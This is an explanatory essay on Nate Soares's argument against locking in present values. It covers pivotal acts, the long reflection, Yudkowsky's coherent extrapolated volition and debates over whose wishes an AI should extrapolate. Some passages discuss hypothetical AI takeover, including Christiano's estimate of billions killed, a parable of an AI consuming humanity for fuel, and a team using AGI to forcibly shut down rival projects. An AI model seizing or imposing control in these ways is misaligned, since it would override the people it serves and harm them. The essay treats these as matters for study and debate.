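# "Don't leave your fingerprints on the future": Nate Soares's argument against locking in today's values

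## What Soares argued and why

Nate Soares is an American AI researcher and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk of human extinction from advanced AI. On 8 October 2022 he published a short post, *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as So8res. He argues that people who gain power over the long-term future through AI should use that power to prevent disaster, and then let a process in which moral views can still grow shape the future.

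The power would come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. MIRI expects AI to go well past that level. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject, Soares and colleagues (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) expect human extinction if researchers build such systems with anything like current methods. Those methods lack alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. In 2022 Soares thought failure at alignment was by far the most likely outcome, but his post is about the case where somebody succeeds.

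One developer's success wouldn't remove the danger, because the next developer might fail. Soares and others therefore talk about a "pivotal act", a large, deliberate intervention that uses AI to end the danger of anyone destroying the world with AGI. In *Pivotal act intentions*, the researcher Andrew Critch criticises a version in which a team with an aligned AGI forcibly shuts down every other AGI project, though perhaps without violence.

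When Soares said that some people would probably have to do something like this, listeners asked whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over everyone's future. Some raised the same objection to building aligned AGI at all. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. That figure rests largely on gut estimates with wide ranges, and it assumes that alignment works, which is the case Soares has in mind. Soares calls the situation an enormous moral hazard, which in this debate means that people who hold power over the future are tempted to use it for their own ends.

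### The argument

Soares grants a good deal of the objection. In an ideal world, he writes, a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would steer the transition to AGI. His argument starts from its absence:

1. No such collaboration exists, and a single global project for all AGI work is out of reach.
2. Somebody must still prevent catastrophe, and the job falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it.
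3. A small group may not directly decide how the future goes.
4. It would be a tragedy for any society to lock in its present morality, and this applies to humanity as a whole today.

Value lock-in, the subject of the last premise, means fixing a set of values so firmly that later generations cannot revise them.

Soares concludes that people with this power should first end the danger, make no lasting decisions in the meantime, and then pass the question of what to do with the future to some healthy process that allows moral growth. He doesn't specify the process. He deliberately leaves out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an older proposal to have an AI work out what people would want if they were wiser, because he finds that many listeners mistake any such plan for another political faction's programme.

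He also rules out some simpler responses. He argues that the world ends if everyone with the power to act declines to use it, and that people who use it to build whatever they personally like are supervillains. He does not think enlarging the group is enough either, because committees work badly now and a binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future would not realistically work.

The first premise is the easiest to dispute with evidence. In a comment on the post, Haydn Belfield said he thought it dangerous to plan on a pivotal act when nobody yet knew whether worldwide collaboration was feasible. He cited arms control as a precedent. Strategists worked out the ideas behind nuclear deterrence around 1960, and the superpowers had an agreement by 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and states signed it four years later. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague of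 Soares who had helped edit the post, doubted that AI would allow so much time. He guessed that people would be unable to keep up within a year, or perhaps five, of the first AI that could match top scientists. He thought an ordinary personal computer would eventually be enough to train an AGI that destroys the world. Belfield agreed that the technology would spread, but he expected it to reach major states long before individuals, giving a few powers a chance to agree on treaties first.

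Belfield's cases show that governments can sign agreements quickly. They are weaker evidence about enforcement, since the biological weapons ban had no verification system and a ban on AGI would achieve little without one. Still, they suggest that "out of reach" is too strong. Critch describes another alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, in which many institutions might together end the danger without any one of them carrying out a pivotal act. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult, but expects relations between laboratories and militaries to be less dangerous if people aim for it than if a single lab plans to act alone. By 2025 Soares, with Bensinger and colleagues, was calling for an aggressive policy response to avert catastrophe, which only makes sense if governments can still do something useful.

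A reader who rejects the first premise for these reasons can still accept the premises about restraint, because a worldwide body could lock in the moral views of its founding year as thoroughly as a company could.

### Humility and fairness

Soares gives two reasons for restraint without separating them. The first is humility, because your present moral views probably contain mistakes you would come to regret, and making them permanent would be a failure even by your own standards. The second is fairness, which he mostly takes for granted. Other people have an equal claim to shape the future, so a corporation, government or nation has no right to impose its moral opinions on them.

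Soares needs both fairness and humility as reasons, because he objects to locking in the opinions of any subset of humanity and also to locking in the opinions of all of it. A ruler with no moral errors left to correct would not need to hold back out of humility, but it would still be unfair for her to decide for everybody. If all living people voted for the same permanent moral code, nobody alive could call this unfair (later generations could), but it would still be rash because everyone can be wrong together.

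Alex Flint, commenting on LessWrong, questioned the fairness half of Soares's argument. He asked why a small group should not directly decide how the future goes if it decides well, since he thought the goal was good decisions, whatever the group's size. He noted that ending slavery, eradicating smallpox and landing on the moon did not look much like worldwide collaborations. Smallpox is a poor example, because the World Health Organization ran that campaign with American and Soviet support. But his question does show that Soares's third premise doesn't follow from humility alone. Flint agreed that nobody should script the future from contemporary moral norms, and he could accept that and still leave the decision to a few wise people.

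Soares guesses that the two reasons would seldom conflict for him, because his wishes, if he thought them through, would include fairness and humanity's ability to choose its own future. But this describes only his own values, and it gives someone who doesn't share them no reason to favor fairness.

### The Roman example

Soares illustrates the case for humility with one historical example. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their specific morals 2,000 years ago, which would have made slavery and killing as public entertainment permanent. He takes the horror of this to show that moral progress is real, and that we should expect our descendants to see some of our own views similarly.

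A commenter on LessWrong replied that locking in Roman values would be no tragedy for a Roman, who should be delighted to see them last forever. Another commenter answered that a Roman who thought longer and knew more would give up many of those values, so locking them in would be like a five-year-old committing to a career. The reply was that historical change is not the same as reflection. If country A conquers country B, the descendants of B's people may hold A's values a century later, whether or not a citizen of B who thought carefully before the conquest would have come to hold them.

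The rejoinder is right about the evidence. Europeans stopped holding Roman values through conquest, conversion, economic change and argument, and of these only argument looks much like reflection. Another commenter sharpened the problem by comparing moral history to a random walk. Even if moral opinion drifted without direction, people in each age would look back and see past views moving steadily closer to their own. Our dislike of Roman morality is therefore poor evidence that a Roman would have come to share it.

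Reflection would probably have changed some of the Roman's values and left others intact, and he couldn't have known in advance which. If he accepted slavery because he believed that some peoples were naturally servile, evidence could have overturned that factual belief. But if he also loved military glory for its own sake, no fact would have refuted that, and he might have gone on loving it after any amount of thought.

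That is enough for a more modest argument, which doesn't require judging Rome. A person who expects to change his mind about something important, without knowing what, has a good reason to wait. The Roman loses little by waiting if his values would survive reflection, since he can make them permanent later, but he loses a great deal if he locks them in first and they would not have survived.

But this works only if waiting is safe, and someone else may take power in the meantime. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present events could fix the long-term future, makes the opposing case well. Declining to lock in good values might seem reckless to a person in power if the alternative is a risk of fascist rule later. The modest argument also gives the Roman a reason only to postpone his decision, not to share it with the Gauls. Soares needs to appeal to fairness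 to justify sharing it, and the example of Rome doesn't support that appeal.

### Protecting the future without deciding it

The plan depends on separating preventing catastrophe from deciding what happens afterwards. Some interventions seem to help with the first without doing the second. In one example from the literature on pivotal acts, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. This gives them centuries to work on alignment, and nobody outside the group has to obey anyone. But it only improves their chance of finding a way to end the danger.

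Ending the danger takes more, because the protection has to last. *What is existential security*, a discussion of the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, points out that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain over a long enough time if the risk never falls. With a constant yearly risk *r*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a risk of one in a thousand per year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting ten thousand. Whoever protects the world must therefore keep every other group from building dangerous AGI for as long as people need to make up their minds.

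Protection this strong would also be useful to a tyrant. Forethought notes that surveillance and similar measures could reduce the risks from new technology while securing the position of those in charge. It describes how temporary power can become permanent: a government that is safe for ten years uses the time to make itself safe for another twenty, and then for forty. This can happen without anyone announcing a decision about the far future. The essay raises the same concern about moral rules, since a world that commits to only a few minimal norms may be led step by step to a much more thorough lock-in.

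The protective half of the plan also requires a moral judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. A commenter called quinn, who strongly endorsed the post, argued that keeping the future free also keeps torture possible, while abolishing suffering would mean imposing a positive vision of the future. Quinn most dreaded being offered a button that would end suffering but lock in quinn's own opinions about what a flourishing life is.

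So the separation is a matter of degree. Under the definition of global value lock-in that Forethought takes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, powerful actors might end up with many different values before lock-in. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it. The definition has no sharp threshold, and almost any successful pivotal act would narrow the set somewhat. Soares's wording is compatible with this, since he asks developers to avoid "unduly" determining the shape of the future. A ban on one dangerous technology, with an end date and a way for later people to repeal it, would determine far less of the future than a permanent moral code.

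### The long reflection

In a footnote, Soares connects his plan to what Ord calls the long reflection, a period after the immediate danger has passed when people work out what is worth doing before anyone does anything irreversible. In the passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord writes that humanity would then have "room to breathe" and could take its time deciding which future it truly wants. The long reflection is the middle phase of Ord's strategy, between reaching safety and achieving humanity's potential. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, the philosopher William MacAskill says the period would begin once extinction risk is basically zero. He values it partly because people with very different pictures of an ideal future might all agree to aim for it.

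Soares argues that once nobody can destroy the world with AGI tomorrow, people can pause to do as much science and weigh as many options as they need. He thinks that simply choosing not to rush would solve a large part of the problem.

He nevertheless prefers a short reflection if a short one suffices, since delay has no value in itself. He also distinguishes the amount of thinking from the calendar time it takes. Uploaded humans (people running as software) or aligned AI systems could do much of the work, and at the 10,000-fold speed of the earlier example, a century of thought would take under four days. The reflection might therefore not be long, which partly answers a reader of Ord's book who asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why a long reflection would be necessary at all once an aligned AGI existed. Soares doesn't mention that a shorter reflection would also give the guard over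 the world less time to fail or become a permanent government.

But speed may not help with every kind of moral change. Forethought considers that moral progress may resemble Max Planck's picture of science, in which older people rarely change their minds and better views arrive with new generations. If so, a few fast minds could get through a century of argument in a week and still miss the changes that new generations would have brought. Handing the thinking to an AI raises a more basic problem, because somebody must first tell it whose wishes to consider and what it means to think them through.

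## How an AI could be asked what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded MIRI, proposed an answer to both questions eighteen years before Soares's post. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a powerful AI should act on the desires people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

Soares left this proposal, CEV for short, out of his main text because listeners take it for one more political faction. Instead, he asks readers to imagine that a small group holds the power to steer the future, and to consider how it could use that power in a way that would work and wouldn't be deeply tragic. He expects the best attempts to reinvent ideas that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had decades ago.

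Yudkowsky gives the AI a question to work on, rather than saying what the future should contain, as a party's programme does. He didn't claim to know the answer. He was also unsure of the question, and warned in the same paper that he might scrap the idea in 2005.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks a helper for it, but the helper knows that the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A would do what Fred asked without helping him, since he wanted that box only because he thought the diamond was inside. Yudkowsky uses "decision" for what Fred actually chose and "volition" for what he would choose if he knew better.

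An AI would work out Fred's volition by combining a model of his mind with everything else it knows and computing what he would choose. This is trivial with the boxes, but much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the question is how to program one. Fred would need years of education first, which might turn him into any of several different people. Yet his present wishes still bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips.

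Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how far a volition lies from the person's present view. The distance is short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained, medium if he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks only short distances are acceptable between human beings, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his view stands. Yudkowsky allows an AI to use longer distances, which is reasonable only if the AI predicts people far better than a politician does.

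### The definition clause by clause

Yudkowsky puts the definition in one sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains each part:

- "Knew more" corrects mistakes of fact, as with the boxes.
- "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people reject in themselves. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In truth he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
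- "Had grown up farther together" tells the AI to model people influencing each other, since nobody develops alone in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" limits the AI to what it can predict. If the future depends on choices that humanity hasn't made yet, the AI leaves them open.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" makes strength count as well as numbers. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.
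- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives people a say in which of their desires the AI considers.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

The clause about Steve is the most open to dispute. More facts and more time would improve almost anybody's judgement, but who we wish we were depends on our ideals, and Fred's ideals happen to be gentle. The same procedure might make a man worse if he admired ruthlessness and was ashamed of his pity. Yudkowsky concedes that most of humanity could turn out selfish when extrapolated, though he thinks it unlikely.

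### What happens when wishes diverge

CEV can work even if people disagree about some things. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on the online reference site Arbital, uses pizza as an example. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, however much they learned, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own pizza. If it can't find agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers have probably defined "want" badly.

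Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to actively steer people toward it. For example, suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. The AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but perhaps it should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate at all, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

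Later in the same paper, he partly withdraws the rule about steering. If every change needed near-unanimity, people might never manage to replace the programmers' procedure, so he suggests that a strong enough majority should be able to rewrite it entirely. This creates a conflict within the proposal, because making the programmers' fingerprints easier to erase also makes it easier for a large majority to override everyone else.

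### The starting procedure and its aims

The programmers write a procedure that Yudkowsky calls the "initial dynamic". It is meant to find out what arrangement people want, which might be a legislature, a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. The programmers need to make it good enough to find its own improvements, which is easier than getting everything right the first time.

This is also why he extrapolates humanity's wishes collectively instead of giving each person an AI that serves their own. A collective procedure could lead to a switch to individual ones, but individual procedures couldn't change the rules that govern how they interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would last forever.

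The paper lists seven aims, three of which closely resemble arguments Soares later made in his post. One is to "encapsulate moral growth". Yudkowsky recalls how recently Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify people later. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. Soares makes the same argument over a longer period with his Roman example.

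Another aim is to keep the programmers from hijacking humankind's destiny. Yudkowsky writes that they are "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. That kind of outsized influence is essentially what Soares means by fingerprints.

Another aim in the paper is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. If the first team to succeed can write in its own values, every other team has a reason to race or sabotage it. Who succeeds first matters much less if all the teams would start the same procedure. Soares reports that alignment researchers often say it shouldn't matter who does the job, as long as they do it correctly.

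Arbital illustrates the hoped-for agreement with two scientists whose figures for the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure or be happy with a figure halfway between. But both could accept an AI that follows good rules of evidence, because each expects the evidence to support his figure. Arbital adds that this is easier to accept before the AI has produced an answer. However, the electron has a definite mass, and it is much less clear whether reflection would bring people's values together in the same way.

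### Advice for ancient Greeks and for enemies

In the first of two thought experiments, the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence. According to Arbital, if they had given it their own values, they would have had it maximize glorious deaths in battle. But suppose they were clever enough to notice that people change their minds, and suspected that they might be wrong about some things. What should they have programmed it to do?

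The Greeks couldn't just tell the AI to do what is right, because the word "right" doesn't give it a question it can compute. Telling it to let values change wouldn't help much either, since not every change is an improvement. A prediction of what people would believe in a thousand years would be a poor guide, because the AI's own actions would affect those beliefs, and by then people might have ruined their minds while trying to modify their brains. Arbital proposes that the Greeks name kinds of change they could recognize as improvements without knowing where those changes would lead, such as learning facts, hearing more arguments and understanding oneself better.

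One objection to Soares's Roman example is that conquest changes values as readily as thought does. A procedure built on these kinds of change partly answers this, because it would aim to include changes that come from thought and exclude those that come from conquest, though it wouldn't guarantee that a Greek would like the result.

In his own thought experiment, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence and careful enough to fear their mistakes. To protect themselves, they ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless because he would never do it. They need advice that he could accept and would want them to follow too.

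Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser self rather than trust his present one, and to include the whole world, because they couldn't persuade him to include only Islam. He would give them the same advice, so he concludes that he should follow it himself. A character called Dennis thinks it fair that he should own the world. The test rules this out too, because Dennis can't name himself in the advice and nobody else has any reason to name him.

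The argument works on people who already doubt themselves. Yudkowsky assumes his terrorists have that doubt, but a believer who is certain that he has the whole truth won't see a need to correct fundamental errors. Even the terrorists who doubt themselves may agree only because each side expects its own view to win. They expect everyone to accept Islam after enough reflection, while Yudkowsky suspects that everyone would end up an atheist. He admits he doesn't know whether two such projects would still have something to fight over.

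### Whose wishes count

Any procedure like this needs an extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes it starts from. Yudkowsky chooses all living humans, weighted equally. Arbital defends this as the obvious group for people to agree on without bargaining, since it includes everyone who could currently support or oppose the project. It also includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI. They have no power to object, but they will live in the resulting future, and ignoring them would be unkind.

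Arbital gives three reasons against adding other mammals directly:

1. People could be wrong about how much animals matter. If they are right to care, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway, whereas putting animals into the base could make a mistake permanent.
2. Animals' extrapolated wishes might be appalling. They might choose a future in which they rule over other, suffering animals.
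3. Some people don't care about animals. Those who do can spend their share of influence on protecting them, and this avoids a fight over who gets to set the rules.

The first two reasons could justify leaving out too many people, as Arbital acknowledges. A team of programmers could use them to leave out everyone else, on the grounds that their own extrapolated wishes would include other people if that were right. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reason, which is political. Animals can't withdraw their support from the project. Neither can the dead, although the living could later choose to include them. In 2004, Yudkowsky had likewise left a later round to decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

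Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the political reading in a discussion of *Moral Alignment*, a post that calls for AI aligned with the good of all sentient beings. He thought people were confusing morality with game theory. In his view, who belongs in the base depends on whom you need to coordinate with, and you can care about a creature without giving it a vote. Another participant argued that if three quarters of the thinking, feeling beings in a society were not human, it would clearly be wrong to count them only as far as humans happened to care about them. Someone on the other side pointed out that a base of half humans and half spiders would give a lot of weight to a future full of prey wrapped in webs.

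Habryka's argument makes equal weighting harder to justify. If the base depends on whom you need to coordinate with, heads of state and employees of AI companies have far more to bargain with than an uncontacted tribe. A critic in the same discussion knew of no bargain that had given everyone in the world equal weight. Habryka replied that a simple rule is the easiest to agree on, and that almost any reasonable division is much better than a fight for control.

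A commenter on the Arbital page had raised a similar objection, and doubted that living humans were an obvious choice. People could also argue for weighting by current influence, or for including everyone who has ever lived or future generations. The commenter added that equal votes would sharply reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, which could give them the motive to fight that equal votes were meant to avoid.

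I think the critics are right that coordination alone doesn't lead to equal weights.

Arbital includes uncontacted tribes largely for moral reasons, even though they are powerless, so animals' inability to complain isn't enough reason to exclude them. The better reason to leave animals out at first is that people could add them later, whereas it might be hard to remove spiders once they had a vote.

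Counting everybody includes counting people who wish others harm. Thomas Cederborg showed that the outcome can then depend heavily on the rules for bargaining. Suppose negotiations start from a lottery that would make one random person dictator, that 1% of people sincerely want a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery is worth about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1% all the resources in exchange for no hell. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the lottery as a starting point.

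### Cosmopolitan values

If the AI extrapolates only humans' wishes, everyone else depends on what humans turn out to care about. Soares is optimistic about this. He says alignment researchers generally take for granted egalitarianism, moral humility, concern for future minds, and a refusal to favor one nation or carbon-based life. These are cosmopolitan values, meaning concern for others whatever their nation, era, species or physical make-up. He even guesses that an AI extrapolating his wishes alone would choose to extrapolate all of humanity's instead, so the two procedures would have nearly the same result. But his evidence comes from a small group of colleagues who chose this work, and it is weak evidence of what the other eight billion people value.

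In a 2023 post on cosmopolitan values, Soares explained why even someone with values this broad should want humans to have a say, rather than let the AI choose its own values. He would be delighted by a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he couldn't understand, and he doesn't need them to share his taste for vanilla ice cream. But the wish for other minds to flourish is itself a human value. An alien ant queen may not care whether we get what we want, even if we are fond of her and hope she gets what she wants. Leaving no fingerprints on the future therefore takes more than building any powerful mind and stepping back, because that mind may not care about anyone else's future.

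The post uses a parable to show that an AI's goals can be complex without being good. An engineer is reassured by the thought that an AI's goals will be complicated. The AI then burns humanity and young alien civilizations for fuel to stage galaxies of puppet shows that nobody watches, in which hardly any two lines are alike.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed in the comments that concern for others isn't guaranteed, but he objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little that it would kill everyone. He argued that humans would devote more than a millionth of their resources to respecting the preferences of weaker creatures. Because humans are the only example we have of a smart mind, he saw little basis for confidence that AIs would devote less than a trillionth. He thought that if AIs devoted a billionth, humans wouldn't have to die.

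Soares replied that there are many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences, and that most of them go badly. An AI might grant wishes that ruin the people who make them. It would also have to decide what a baby's preferences are, and whether to let the baby grow up. He thought that doing right by people requires something close to extrapolating their volition. Christiano answered that anybody trying to help would notice that people didn't want to die, and would try something else. Soares conceded slightly, allowing at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

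Christiano has the stronger argument about survival, since leaving people alone takes much less philosophy than giving them a good future. But his argument doesn't support letting an AI choose its own values. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought that handing over control would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill them. Another commenter asked why an AI with a trace of kindness couldn't also have a trace of cruelty, and Christiano replied that he was arguing only against complete indifference.

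An AI's concern for others matters more here than its resemblance to humans. The essay *Niceness is unnatural* says that an AI with broad cosmopolitan virtues might be fine even if it didn't share human tastes in art or humor. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same view in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They call a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans dystopian.

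They also describe a "cosmic paradox of tolerance". Most possible minds aren't cosmopolitan, so people who want a varied future can't give control of it to a mind that would make everything the same. A mature civilization might someday create some minds that don't value variety, with suitable guardrails, but it shouldn't give them absolute power. This limit is sensible, though it deliberately imposes one human value, the preference for variety, on the future.

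### A target for a later AI

In 2004 Yudkowsky presented CEV as the goal for the superintelligence his institute hoped to build. Arbital instead proposes it for a second AI, because the target is too difficult for a first attempt. A CEV system would act on its own with no fixed end point, its goal refers to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" depends on value judgements. The programmers might first have to build an AI that can learn what people mean, then ask it to carry out CEV.

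The first AI should instead do a limited job, such as a fairly simple pivotal act. CEV is then what everyone can agree in advance to try next. Soares recommends the same order, with safety first and lasting decisions later. This order also leaves a period when some people control a very powerful AI and the system meant to take over from them doesn't exist yet. Arbital suggests setting up commitments or checks and balances beforehand, so that those people are still working on CEV when the time comes.

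## Whether a handover can be neutral between values

If the people who control the first powerful AI hand the future over as planned, they still have to choose a procedure to hand it to, and that choice may pass on their own values. The longest critical thread under Soares's post is about this problem. A commenter took Soares to mean that some neutral procedure could let values evolve without favoring any of them, and replied that no such procedure exists, because whoever picks one privileges some morals over others. The commenter didn't consider this a disaster, and thought people should pick a good procedure and admit that it reflects their own values.

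### Where the train lines split

The critic borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Red Line and the Green Line share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so passengers following either line agree about where to go next. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. Most everyday moral problems lie on the shared stretch, where a utilitarian and a Catholic will both tell you not to rob your neighbor. The question of what to do with a galaxy lies far past the split, where the theories disagree. Alexander adds that the lines also split within each person. He has the intuition that he should follow all of them at once, so every destination past the split repels him.

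Extrapolating someone's values means extending them beyond the judgments that person has already made, and the critic argues that several extensions fit those judgments. More evidence may not help to choose between them. A defender of Soares had compared morality to chess, whose rules two players can discuss and be wrong about. The critic replied that you can settle a question about the rules of chess by looking them up. But you could learn everything about fish and still not know whether you care about their suffering, because there are several ways to turn a person's conflicting reactions into a set of preferences. Somebody has to supply the standard for doing so. The critic saw some chance that it would come indirectly from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

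Yudkowsky had granted the general point in 2004, writing, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He thought different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and he didn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. He also noted that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might change humanity's destiny as much as their choices did. But he objected to programmers imposing their own commandments on everyone else.

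### Neutral between values or between people

The defender thought the critic had misread Soares. On the defender's reading, the rule about fingerprints means that whoever operates the AGI should not favor their present values over other people's, or over the values people would develop if their moral understanding improved. It doesn't require a future with no basis in human values. The defender was happy to give up the word "neutral" if it means free of value judgements. If it means free of choices that look arbitrary to human beings, nobody yet knows how many such choices CEV requires, though the defender guessed there would be few or none on high-stakes moral questions.

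A football referee can be neutral between the teams without being neutral about whether football should have rules. Soares needs only the first kind of neutrality, which settles most of the dispute. His wording causes some of the confusion, since a future that is great "on its own terms" sounds like one that nobody's values have shaped.

The defender's guess about arbitrary choices is harder to accept, as another exchange under the post shows. One commenter worried that when a CEV procedure models people influencing each other, some of them would threaten others or push them into giving up their independence. When somebody suggested an algorithm that prevents coercion, the first commenter replied that a definition of coercion also expresses values, and that different definitions would probably lead to different stable results. For example, a definition might or might not count a father's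 threat of damnation against his son as coercion. Either choice treats all living people alike, but the two could produce very different futures.

Arbital describes a version of CEV that is openly partial. Suppose that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would be glad to let others own and hurt artificial people, as long as they themselves were among the owners. The AI would handle this in stages:

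1. It works out what everyone on Earth would want.
2. It works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by their contributions, and gives them a yes-or-no vote on the first result.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again, and a second no shuts the AI down safely.

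The contributors can't amend anything, but only they have a veto. The veto is a fingerprint in the defender's sense because it distinguishes them from other people. Arbital's justification is that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built. That is persuasive when the alternative is slavery, but less so if the contributors merely dislike what everyone else wants, and the procedure relies on their extrapolated selves to distinguish the two cases.

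Even a procedure that treated all living people equally would favor them over people not yet born. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis feared that one generation would master human nature and choose the values of all later ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that CEV's programmers resemble the people Lewis feared, and that even a worldwide democratic process would involve only a small fraction of the people it affected.

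Carlsmith denies that choosing another being's values must be tyranny. He imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy. You have chosen what Bob will value, but you haven't overridden anyone's wishes, as you would if you broke into Alice's house and altered her brain. Bob is as free as anybody else to act on his values. Parents can't avoid this kind of influence either, since a young child has no settled values for them to defer to.

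Carlsmith doesn't think the distinction solves every problem of this kind, and it creates one for Soares. If choosing Bob's values does Bob no wrong, then a ruler who fills the future with people who love her moral code may do them no wrong either. Soares could still appeal to fairness on behalf of the living people she shut out of the decision, but he would have to rely mostly on humility to object on behalf of the unborn.

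### When negotiations fail

A choice that looks purely technical can decide the outcome. The lottery that Thomas Cederborg criticized is impartial in that it gives everyone the same chance of becoming dictator, but it also lets the 1% who want a hell for everyone else demand the whole future.

The result doesn't depend on the exact numbers in his example. If a share *p* of people want hell, and hell is *k* times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth (1 − *p*) − *pk* to everyone else, counting heaven as 1. This is negative whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1), which is just under 1% when *k* is 100. A smaller group could still demand large concessions. If one person in 200 wants hell, the lottery is worth 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, so the others should accept a deal that leaves them half the future's resources, assuming that value is proportional to resources.

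Giving everybody an equal share of resources instead of a lottery ticket doesn't help if the 1% can spend their share on tormenting people, because the calculation gives the same result. If everyone instead gets an equal share when talks fail, and nobody may use it to hurt others, the 99% start from 0.99 and the 1% have nothing to threaten them with. Each of these fallbacks treats people equally, but the last one doesn't count a wish to torment others as a claim on the future. Whoever writes the procedure has to make that moral judgement.

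### Whether it matters who does the job

These choices would matter less if reflection led people to much the same conclusions whatever views they started with. Soares suggests something like this when he says it shouldn't matter who does the job. He describes a "path-independent attractor-well", meaning a range of outcomes that any careful builder's procedure would settle into.

Soares guesses that extrapolating him alone would change little. This depends less on convergence than it appears to, because he expects his extrapolated self to hand the decision to everyone else, and two people with opposite values could both do that. Someone who still wanted to own the world after any amount of reflection would not, so it matters at least that such a person isn't the one extrapolated.

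As another example, the defender said that extrapolating only people whose names start with a vowel would probably give about the same result as extrapolating everybody. This is plausible, but the reason is merely statistical. A group that large roughly resembles the whole population, even if no two of its members ever come to agree.

One commenter confidently predicted that they, their wife, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin would have four quite different CEVs, even if each CEV kept the planet in existence. Another doubted that people from different periods and cultures, including ancient Romans, would nearly agree after enough reflection, unless the designers had rigged the procedure to produce modern Western liberal values.

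Somebody replied that it depends on what the AI extrapolates. They argued that at a certain level of abstraction those four minds are the same, and all differ from nonhuman minds. An AI could identify the way of making decisions that humans share, improve it by its own standards, and build a good world for that kind of mind. The person who raised the four examples doubted that humans share a design specific enough for this, and said the result wouldn't be anyone's own CEV in a useful sense.

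The objection is strong. The reply presents an AI that looks only at what all humans share as being in the spirit of the original proposal, though it acknowledges some interpretation. But Yudkowsky's paper defines coherence as strong agreement between many individual volitions. The AI in the reply gets its agreement by discarding whatever people disagree about, and somebody must decide how much to discard, which is again a choice between values.

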